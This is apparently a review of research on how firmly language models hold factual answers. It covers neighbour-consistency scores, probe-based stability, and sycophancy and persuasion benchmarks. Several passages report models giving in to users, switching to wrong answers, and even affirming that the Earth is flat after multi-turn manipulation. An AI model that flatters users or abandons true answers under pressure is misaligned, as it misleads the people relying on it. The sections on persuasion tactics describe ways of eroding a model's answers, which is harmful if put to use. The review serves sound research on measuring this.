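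Even a test that takes little compute has to be judged against signals that take no extra compute. Bao and colleagues used agreement across seven versions to decide which questions to pass from a small model to GPT-5.5. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points over the best alternative they tried, but the gain was below one point in three of the four settings. In their study of difficulty, solution length, which can be measured from a single answer, had correlations of 0.489 and 0.573, about as high as those for disagreement across the seven versions.

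## Stability among related facts and the model's other beliefs

A model can keep an answer under every rewording and still contradict it when asked about something closely related. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a model to name the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a railway line began. It correctly answered "Belfast" in every sample, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered "No". They then showed it a passage claiming that, according to verified records, the junction at the other end of the line was in Waldo County, and the model changed its answer to the junction.

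People who firmly believe something can usually draw on other beliefs that support it. If they know where Belfast is, they have a reason to distrust the passage, which they wouldn't have if they had only memorised the answer. Researchers have looked for such support in a model's answers to related questions and, more recently, in its internal activity.

### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu and colleagues call their measure Neighbor-Consistency Belief. They started from 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with equal numbers from natural science, social science, the arts and sport. For each fact, a language model wrote nine neighbouring questions based on the correct answer, three of each kind in the table. The table's examples are for "Who directed *Fight Club*?", and its last column gives made-up results for one model.

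| Kind of neighbour | Example | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute of the answer | "Is David Fincher a film director?" | 1.0 |
| Something that follows from it | "Had David Fincher directed a feature film by 2000?" | 0.9 |
| A choice between similar names | "Who directed *Zodiac*: Fincher, Tarantino or Coppola?" | 0.4 |

A solver model then had to reach the intended answer without seeing it, another model checked the question against web searches, and three people reviewed the remaining questions, keeping those that at least two of them approved. This left an average of 7.84 neighbours per fact. The checks still let through at least one ambiguous question, which asks whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. It means Queen Emma, but a model's "No" may be about a different person.

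To compute the score, Xu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to the original question and 10 to each neighbour, all in separate prompts. If p* is the share of correct answers to the original question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbours, the score is

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

With p* = 1 and the three neighbours in the table, S is 0.36^(1/3), or 0.71. The second factor is a geometric mean, so the score is 0 if the model always gets one neighbour wrong, however well the model does on the others.

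The argument for the score is Bayesian. Xu and colleagues assume that a correct answer comes either from a connected body of knowledge or from one memorised fact. In the first case the model should answer nearly every neighbouring question correctly, and in the second it can only guess. Eight correct answers to yes-or-no questions would then be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely if the knowledge is connected. But the argument leaves out a model that has memorised many separate facts about a famous director without connecting them, which would score just as high. Correct answers about Fincher are therefore good evidence that the model knows a lot about him, but weaker evidence that its answer about *Fight Club* depends on that knowledge.

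Neighbor-Consistency Belief also requires an answer key. If a model firmly held the answer that Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, and all its other answers fitted that one, it would score 0. The score therefore measures how well a model's other knowledge supports a correct answer, which is narrower than how firmly the model holds an answer, right or wrong. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate consistency from accuracy. It uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and checks whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the text continues. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, although the models that received it also made more logical errors.

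### Interference tests

The largest effect that Xu and colleagues report comes from a preliminary test. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before asking each question again, they inserted a conversation in which several invented AI agents gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They attribute such collapses to mild interference, but a unanimous group exerts strong pressure, and a person might reasonably give its view some weight. Perfect self-consistency is also less demanding than it sounds, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If a one-word answer had a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1, with a single alternative, sampling at 0.7 would raise it to 0.96, and 30 samples would all agree about 28% of the time.

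In some of the main tests, an invented peer gives a wrong answer, or a passage attributes a false claim to a source such as a social media post or an academic paper. In others, the interference is mild, and the peer or passage only mentions true facts about a wrong candidate. For example, one model had always named Queen Emma as co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii. After reading a single exchange confirming that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, it named Victoria instead.

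Xu and colleagues used only facts with perfect self-consistency, and compared the 35% that had the highest neighbour scores to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows accuracy after a single piece of interference. Accuracy before the interference was at least 99.4% in every group.

| Model | Peers, low-scoring facts | Peers, high-scoring facts | Sources, low-scoring facts | Sources, high-scoring facts |
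|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

High-scoring facts did 8 to 12 points better than low-scoring ones, a useful difference among answers that self-consistency can't distinguish, but they still lost 11 to 19 points. The gap was much wider at the extremes for Qwen3-30B, with accuracy after peer interference of 49.0% for the lowest-scoring 5% of facts and 87.7% for the highest-scoring 5%, though each group contains only 36 facts. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the gap showed no clear trend with size.

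Accuracy fell further under more pressure. When all six peers gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was about 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. Accuracy was considerably higher for both groups of facts when one of the six peers was correct. The same model reached only 33.8% against a unanimous group in the preliminary test, so the size of the drop must depend a good deal on the questions and the exact prompt.

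Reasoning before answering did not reliably protect answers from interference. This reasoning lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on high-scoring facts from 85.4% to 66.1% when the interference came from sources. Asking the model to reconsider after it had answered raised accuracy to 90.2%.

High-scoring facts were also better known. A language model rated their popularity at about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for low-scoring facts, and also rated them easier. Xu and colleagues don't compare facts of equal popularity, so part of the advantage may come from how often the fact itself appeared in training rather than from its neighbours. They don't compare output probabilities either. The model might give 30 identical answers both for an obscure fact, where the answer has a probability of 0.90, and for a famous one, where it has a probability of 0.999. That difference could also explain which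 answer changes.

### Training a model to keep its answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts more stable. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B usually got wrong and trained the model on them in three ways. One version was trained on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers, and another on 10,000 questions and answers based on supporting evidence.

The third method, Structure-Aware Training, starts with two copies of the model trained on paraphrases. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives only the question. The other, the student, receives the same question after a passage about neighbouring facts or from ordinary web pages. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's, so it learns to answer as though the passage weren't there.

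| | Before training | Paraphrases | Supporting evidence | Structure-Aware Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 4.8% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy with misleading peers | 8.2% | 20.1% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy with misleading sources | 4.6% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 63.0% |

Structure-Aware Training averaged 60.6% under interference, 27 points more than the better of the other two methods. Xu and colleagues describe this as reducing brittleness by about 30%. Models trained this way scored close to the other trained versions on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

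The experiment doesn't establish that the student model learned how the facts fit together, although the method's name suggests it did. The training objective covers only the answer to the original question, and the training is partly meant to teach the model to ignore ordinary web text. The model may have learned to disregard whatever comes before these 100 questions. It also received extra training on 30,000 examples after the paraphrase stage. A model trained to ignore misleading passages could ignore corrections too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to protect false information from contrary evidence.

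### Graded belief stability

Neighbor-Consistency Belief puts each neighbouring question in a separate prompt, so it doesn't test what happens to one belief in the presence of another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tests this using a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Its measure adapts Leitgeb's all-or-nothing requirement that a belief stay probable enough given anything else the believer hasn't ruled out. The adapted measure counts how often a belief meets this requirement.

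A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something about a sentence from a language model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes the sentence. To train the probe, researchers give the model thousands of labelled sentences, record the activations, and fit the probe to the labels without changing the model itself.

Here the labels are "true", "false" and "neither". The "neither" sentences are about names that a program made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". After calibration, the probe gives each new sentence three probabilities that add up to 1. The calculation then has five steps:

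1. Sort every test statement by its most probable label. "True" counts as a belief, "false" as a disbelief, and "neither" as suspended judgement.
2. Find the belief with the lowest probability of "true". That probability is the threshold, t. With three labels it can't be lower than about 0.33.
3. Pair each belief P with every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, and write the sentence "Given x, P."
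4. Use another probe, trained on sentences of this form, to get the probability that the whole sentence is true.
5. Divide the number of statements x for which this probability exceeds t by the number of statements tried. The result is the stability of P, from 0 to 1.

Take six statements about cities, with invented probabilities:

| Statement | True | False | Neither | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
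| Paris is in France | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Belief |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Belief |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Belief |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Suspended |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Suspended |
| Surat is in Chile | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Disbelief |

The weakest belief is about Lima, so the threshold is 0.58. The statement about Surat drops out because the model disbelieves it. Each of the three beliefs then faces four others:

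| Belief | Given Paris is in France | Given Oslo is in Norway | Given Lima is in Peru | Given Oslo is in Sweden | Given Norminsk is in Jamoates | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.72 | – | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.52 | 0.52 | – | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0/4 = 0 |

The beliefs about Paris and Oslo start with the same probability, but the one about Oslo is less stable because the model hasn't ruled out a rival claim. The measure is meant to detect this difference.

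In the same example, "Oslo is in Sweden" lowers the figure for Paris from 0.80 to 0.60, even though it has no bearing on Paris. This happens because of how Dies and colleagues label the training sentences. If x is true or neither, "Given x, P" gets the same label as P. If x is false, the whole sentence is labelled "neither", even when P is true. A coherent set of estimates would therefore give "Given x, P" the probability that P is true and x is not false. For Paris that is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, since x has a 0.25 chance of being false.

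An ordinary conditional probability would stay at 0.80, because it is the probability of P if x is true. It could also rise if x supported P. If the estimates are coherent, the figure in step 4 can't rise above P's own probability even when x supports P, and doubt about x counts against P. This limit also means that the weakest belief always gets a stability of 0. Real probes follow this pattern only approximately. At most 0.21% of pairs met the conditions for coherence exactly, although the typical adjustment needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability depending on the subject.

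Dies and colleagues say that their figure is not the standard probability of a conditional, and they also tried a version closer to the standard one. This version uses only the cases in which "Given x, P" is either true or false, and computes the share in which it is true. In the example, Paris gets 0.89 given any of the other statements, Oslo gets 0.85 given "Oslo is in Sweden", and Lima gets about 0.73. All exceed 0.58, so all three beliefs have a stability of 1.

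With real models, scores from the second version also clustered near 1, although the two versions ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways in every setting. A stability score of 0.75 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores from the same method.

### What graded stability predicts

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Average stability was highest for cities, where the median across models was 0.88, followed by words at 0.74 and medicines at 0.71. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

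A belief's stability partly reflects how probable it is. Dies and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts stability from the probe's probability of "true". On beliefs left out of the fitting, the curve explained a median of 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words. Random error could explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it, because different models tended to be more or less stable than predicted on the same statements. These deviations were positively correlated for 99% of the pairs of models, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The correlation could come from something the models share, such as knowing certain facts well, or from the statements and the probing method, which were the same for every model.

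A behavioural test gives some evidence that the remaining variation matters. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had nearly the same probe probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, objected three times without giving a reason, and recorded the probability of its original answer after each objection. On average, this probability changed more for the less stable belief in 10 of the 12 models in each of the three subjects.

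The differences were small and uncertain. The median gap in movement was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The 36 results are not independent, because each model appears three times and all the models judged the same sets of statements.

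Movement here means change in either direction. If the probability of an answer rose from 0.70 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 as the objections continued, the belief would get a movement score of 0.09, even though the model had become more confident. The test therefore shows that the probabilities of less stable beliefs change more, but not that those beliefs are easier to dislodge.

Matching on the probe's probability also doesn't control for output probability. Two beliefs might both get 0.80 from the probe while the model gives "True" an output probability of 0.99 for one and 0.75 for the other. If the less stable beliefs tended to start with lower output probabilities, those probabilities alone might predict which beliefs would change.

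### Whether a probe reads the model's belief

There is good reason to think these probes detect something in the model. A small classifier has no geographic information of its own, and the test cities never appeared in its training data. If it correctly classifies "The city of Surat is located in India" as true, the information must come from the language model's activations. The training sentences also included negations, on which some of the earlier probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined had failed.

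But training fits the probe to the facts without checking whether the model's own answers match them. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers. "Neither" is also a doubtful label for suspended judgement, because all of its training examples contain made-up names. The probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, and it might miss cases where the city is familiar but the model has no firm answer about its country.

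*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, allows a direct comparison between probes and answers. It introduced P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), which tests whether true statements still count as true when statements that are neither true nor false start to count as true. Some of these added statements were about unfamiliar inventions like Norminsk. Others came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

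P-StaT applies the change in two ways. With prompts, researchers put 100 of the invented or fictional statements in front of a question about a true one, and ask the model whether it is true, false or neither. With probes, they relabel those statements as true, train a new probe, and see which true statements it no longer sorts as true. They call each loss a retraction. The first version of the study covered 16 models and reported these retractions, as a percentage of all judgements about true statements:

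| Subject | Probe, unfamiliar inventions | Probe, fiction | Probe, random numbers | Prompt, unfamiliar inventions | Prompt, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Unfamiliar inventions caused the most retractions in every row, by both methods. The prompt figures understate the effect because they include statements that the models never accepted and so couldn't retract. Of the statements they had initially accepted, the models retracted 59% for cities, 66% for medicines and 53% for words after unfamiliar inventions. Some models may have taken the 100 strange statements as a hint that "neither" was the expected answer, and a change to "neither" counts as a retraction.

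A revised version with 21 models measures retractions as a share of accepted statements. When the models were tested with prompts, the median share retracted after unfamiliar inventions was again about half or more in two of the three subjects. Unfamiliar inventions still tended to cause more retractions than fiction when the context contained only 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline was a context of true statements instead of no context.

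With probes, however, retractions were below 2%, 4% and 8% in the three subjects, far below the 32.7% for words. Because the figure changed this much between versions of one study, it probably depended more on the measurement than on the models.

A probe retraction also involves no change in the language model, which never receives the new labels. The old and new probes classify the same activations differently. The test measures how close the activations for invented statements are to those for true ones, since a probe that has to group the two together may place its boundary elsewhere. The column for random numbers shows roughly how many retractions retraining alone can cause. Those "statements" were lists of random numbers with no meaning, and for cities they caused nearly as many retractions as the invented statements did.

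The two methods also disagreed before any relabelling. In the first version, the probes classified 94% of the true city statements as true, but the prompted models labelled only 61% of them true. For medicines the figures were 77% and 41%, and for words 70% and 40%. The models may have encoded information that their answers didn't reflect, or the multiple-choice format may have interfered with their answers. Either way, the probe results are a poor predictor of how these models answer when prompted.

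Findings are less likely to depend on one classifier if different probes give similar results. For graded stability, Dies and colleagues broadly reproduced their main results with another standard classifier. A simpler probe, based on the average activations for each label, gave weaker and less consistent results. Dies and colleagues treat the probes' probabilities as estimates of the support a statement has in the model's activations, and don't claim to have observed the model's credences. Neither study changed the activations to test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

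### The choice of statements

A stability score depends on which statements the belief is tested against. In the cities example, "Oslo is in Norway" scores 0.75 only because the set contains "Oslo is in Sweden". Without that statement, it would score 1. If the set had four more made-up towns, and none of them pushed the belief below the threshold, the score would be 7/8, or 0.88, even though the model's belief about Oslo would be the same.

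The threshold is even more sensitive to the choice of statements. Without the Lima statement, it would be 0.80, the probability of the weakest remaining belief. None of the figures for Paris or Oslo exceeds 0.80, so the stability of both beliefs would drop to 0, even though Paris had been perfectly stable. A real test set is much larger, so losing one statement will usually matter less, but the weakest belief still determines the threshold for all the others. Some of the difference between cities, medicines and words may therefore come from the statements in each set, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge.

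They also give every statement equal weight, though most of the statements are unrelated to each other. For a typical belief about Oslo, nearly all the test sentences pair it with an unrelated fact, as in "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway". This is closer to putting neutral text in front of a question than to checking whether a belief fits with related ones.

Neighbor-Consistency Belief takes the opposite approach and uses a few questions chosen for their relevance. Its scores therefore depend on who writes the questions, but the number of questions seems to matter little. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with a random fifth of the neighbours, about two per fact, and the high-scoring facts still resisted interference better. A version of graded stability could likewise give more weight to statements about Oslo or Norway when testing a belief about Oslo. Dies and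 colleagues note that a different weighting would define a related but distinct notion of stability, and they leave open which one best predicts a model's behaviour.

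## Stability when a user disagrees

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the misleading text came from invented peers and sources, but in everyday use the disagreement more often comes from the user. To imitate this, a researcher running a challenge test asks a question, records the answer, objects without giving evidence, and records the model's next answer. A model that names David Fincher and still names him after "I don't think that's right" has stuck to its answer. The flip rate is the share of answers the model changes.

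Counting how often an answer flips misses partial shifts, as it does with paraphrases, so *Pander Score* (2026) argues for measuring how far the answer moves towards the user's view. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives in to the user in 20% of its replies would show no flips in a test that records only its most likely reply. Dies and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the answer's probability in their test of graded stability. Tone can also mislead a scorer. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model may apologise and agree that the user has a point without changing its claim.

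The flip rate also depends on how readily the model defers to users, so a model that never backed down would look firm even about its guesses, and a very deferential one would look unsure even of basic arithmetic.

An objection is also slight evidence that an answer is wrong, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. *BASIL* (2025) therefore treats a user's stated belief as evidence and judges the model's response against Bayes' theorem. Suppose users object to 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. After one objection to a yes-or-no answer, an ideal reasoner's confidence in the answer would fall from 0.99 to 0.98, from 0.80 to 0.63, or from 0.60 to 0.39. The reasoner should change its answer only in the last case. If the same user repeats the objection, its confidence should change little, because the repetition isn't independent evidence.

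### What the objection contains

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tried five objections on three open models. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each model kept, averaged over four sets of questions.

| The user's reply, in short | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reconsider your answer" | 45% | 78% | 51% |
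| "Are you sure your answer is correct?" | 42% | 71% | 73% |
| "Revisit your solution" | 46% | 78% | 58% |
| "Hmm, I'm not sure your answer is correct" | 41% | 62% | 55% |
| "Your answer is incorrect" | 42% | 57% | 43% |

Gemma and Mistral kept the fewest correct answers when the user flatly contradicted them, but otherwise the strength of the objection explains little. Mistral kept far fewer correct answers after a polite request to reconsider than after "Are you sure?", and Llama did about equally badly whatever the user wrote. Like other stability tests, a challenge test needs a comparison run, in this case one without any objection.

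Naming a rival answer matters more. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, reported that models give way more often when the user objects before they answer than after. But at the two mildest of its four levels of pressure, only the early objection named a rival answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in the later objection too, the share of replies that matched it rose by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. In three of five comparisons, the models now gave way less often to the early objection than to the later one. Part of the rise is expected, because a model that hasn't been given a rival answer can drop its own without switching to that one.

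*Not One Belief* (2026) also varies the objection and the rival answer separately. For short factual answers, almost all of the effect came from the rival answer. "It was Tarantino" should therefore shift a model's answer much more than "I think you're wrong".

Even the instruction that tells a model how to format its reply can change how often the model gives way. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, one small Qwen model then gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. A ranking of models based on a single template is therefore not very reliable.

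It is also unclear which kinds of model defer most. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of expressing a belief on 16 models, and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to defer to the user less. Earlier studies reviewed in *Not One Belief* found the opposite for both size and training. The tests used different questions and models, so neither result is safe to generalise.

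### Comparing answers within one model

Deference, by definition, doesn't depend on the question, so deference alone can't explain why a model reliably keeps some answers and drops others when a user raises the same objection to all of them.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and each changes 40 answers when the user objects. The researcher sorts each model's answers by confidence into five groups of 20:

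| Confidence | Model A: answers changed | Model B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16 | 9 |
| Second lowest | 12 | 6 |
| Middle | 8 | 8 |
| Second highest | 4 | 10 |
| Highest | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Both models have a flip rate of 40%, but Model A changes its low-confidence answers and keeps its high-confidence ones. Model B's changes are unrelated to its confidence, as one would expect if it had a 40% chance of changing its answer to any question. The rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

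Deference could explain Model B's behavior, but so could differences in firmness, which can vary while credence stays the same. The researcher could repeat the test with differently worded objections. If the model kept the same answers each time, something about those answers would explain why. Deference would be the better explanation if the answers it kept changed each time.

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a 2025 conference paper, turns this comparison into a standard. It calls a model "belief-consistent" if, on average, the model doesn't abandon its more confident answers more often than its less confident ones. A model can meet this standard even if it often defers to users.

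Pal and colleagues applied the same idea to seven models, using questions on general facts, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of computer code. To measure confidence, they asked each model whether the answer it had just given was true or false and used the probability of the reply, as Matta and colleagues did. For the three open models, they also used self-consistency over 100 samples as a second measure. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept.

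The correlation was positive in 36 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, and negative in four:

| Model | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General facts | −0.89 |
| Mistral Small | Graduate-level science | −0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Graduate-level science | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | −0.16 |

With only ten groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. By that standard, 24 combinations clearly showed the expected order, one clearly reversed it, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The measure also ignores the size of the differences. If Model A had changed 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 answers in the five groups, it would still have scored 1, although its confidence would have mattered much less.

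All four negative results used the true-or-false probabilities. On general facts, Llama's correlation was −0.89 by that measure but +0.64 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence from repeated samples. The model and the questions were the same, so the reversal may be due more to how they measured confidence than to how Llama defends its answers.

Averaged over the four datasets, every model kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The gap was wide for Gemini 2.5 Pro (61% against 27%) and narrow for GPT-4o mini (69% against 61%). When Pal and colleagues told Llama to hold on to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest, the average correlation between its stability and its sampled confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.75.

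Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models, including the more recent GPT-5.4. They sampled 100 answers to each multiple-choice question from each model (50 from GPT-5.4) and separated the questions on which all the samples agreed from the rest. After the model chose from four options, the user suggested an incorrect fifth option. The table shows how often the models switched to it.

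| Questions | Seven-model average, samples agreed | Seven-model average, samples varied | GPT-5.4, samples agreed | GPT-5.4, samples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, models switched more often when their samples had varied than when they had been unanimous. The rate of switching after unanimous samples is better read as an upper limit on deference for those questions than as a measure of "pure sycophancy", Guo and colleagues' term for deference with no uncertainty behind it. Unanimous samples don't prove certainty, since an answer with a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of appearing in all 100 samples. The fifth option was also new to the model,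 which may sometimes have preferred it on its merits.

### Having the user assert and deny the same fact

Another way to detect deference is to reverse the user's opinion. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) uses 2,000 statements supported by evidence. The user claims to know that a statement is correct in one run and that it is incorrect in a separate run, and the model has to agree or disagree each time.

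| User calls the statement correct | User calls it incorrect | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Disagrees | Treated the statement as true both times |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Treated the statement as false both times |
| Agrees | Agrees | Followed the user |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | Opposed the user |

The assertion rate is the share of statements in the first two rows. The pair of runs can distinguish a model that believes a statement from one that is agreeing with whoever is speaking, which a single challenge can't do. But the pair doesn't show why a model followed the user on a particular statement, since the model may have had no view of its own. Lee and Chowdhary therefore added a third run, in which the user doesn't know whether the statement is true, and asked the model for its confidence.

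In that neutral run, five of the seven models had stated significantly higher confidence about the statements on which they later kept their position than about the others. The gap was large for o3-mini (about 89% against 71%) and small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81% against 78%). It was reversed for GPT-4o mini, which stated about 71% confidence for statements on which it kept its position and 76% for the others.

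Most models also kept their position more often on statements they had judged wrongly in the neutral run than on those they had judged correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. A high assertion rate is therefore not evidence that a model knows the facts. Lee and Chowdhary compare this pattern to the overconfidence of people who know little about a subject.

Part of what looks like deference to users may be a general tendency to follow claims in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes two controls. One attributes the same false claim to someone other than the user, and the other varies who will see the model's answer. If a model adopts the claim just as often when the user can't see the reply, approval-seeking is a poor explanation.

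### Persuasion over several turns

A user who keeps arguing applies more pressure than one who objects once. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, exposed six models to up to four rounds of persuasion on yes-or-no questions. The messages, which GPT-4o wrote, repeated a false claim or supported it with logic, credentials or emotion. After each round, the researchers asked the question and read the answer from the probability of the first token. They kept these checks out of the conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

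Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong within four rounds. These are the scores without any additional persuasion tactics:

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
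| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smallest model made 82.5% of its answer changes in the first round. But larger models did not always do better, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen outperformed the 72-billion-parameter version on two of the three datasets.

The score favours models that start with fewer right answers. A model that starts with 100 right answers out of 100 and loses 30 scores 70, while one that starts with 50 and loses 20 scores 80, even though it lost 40% of its right answers rather than 30%. Huang and colleagues also chose questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, but the six tested models may have been less confident on them.

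The researchers then asked the models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. They expected this to increase robustness, because people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to defend it better, but average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points on average, and the larger Qwen became less robust in every condition. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B mostly improved. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a score may expose hidden uncertainty or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer, but they didn't test either explanation.

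Before a model changed its answer, its stated confidence usually fell round by round from an average of 4.2, so the scores give some warning of a change. But asking for a score can affect how likely the model is to keep its answer, so a researcher who wants to measure both confidence and stability should do so in separate conversations.

Simply telling GPT-4o mini to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments had an even larger effect, raising its robustness from 60.1% to 95.0% on a set of questions where the models had proved vulnerable. The instruction contained no information about the questions, so deference, rather than weakly held answers, probably explains much of the earlier giving way.

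### Sustained argument against basic facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put models under longer pressure to abandon five facts: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on. This is different from certainty, because a person can be certain of something trivial and give it up without having to change many other beliefs.

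The user never offered evidence against the facts. In some messages, they argued that a model only repeats patterns in its training data and so knows nothing. In others, they appealed to friendship and trust, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. In the rest, they criticised how the model argued, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then gracefully evading it.

All eight models in the first round, from October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually gave in to the user, typically after three to eight turns. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 even stated that the Earth is flat. Gemini and DeepSeek models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship.

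The successors that Sokol and colleagues tested in February 2026 differed much more from one another. An earlier version of the study reports that GPT-5.2 gave way on none of the five facts in 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also held out on every fact. Opus 4.6 described the user's manipulation step by step, and Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation. The later version reports that even the resistant models gave way once the user turned to criticising how they argued.

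GPT-5.2 also offered to reason from "The Earth is flat" as a premise, but declined to affirm it as a fact. A simple count of flips would miss this distinction. Reasoning from a premise requires no change of belief, as when people discuss a novel or follow an opponent's argument.

The earlier version did not always apply this distinction consistently. It counted DeepSeek Reasoner as abandoning 2 + 2 = 4, although the model had agreed to work within the user's perspective and said its replies would not be claims about the world outside the conversation. The later version excludes answers that a model explicitly presents as hypothetical or accommodating, but a model may still be playing along without saying so.

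The scoring also counts a model as giving way if it suspends judgement or fails in just one of five runs, so the results show that failure is possible but not how common it is. Sokol and colleagues didn't test ordinary facts against the same arguments, so the experiment can't establish whether the models protect basic facts more than trivial ones, as epistemic entrenchment would require.

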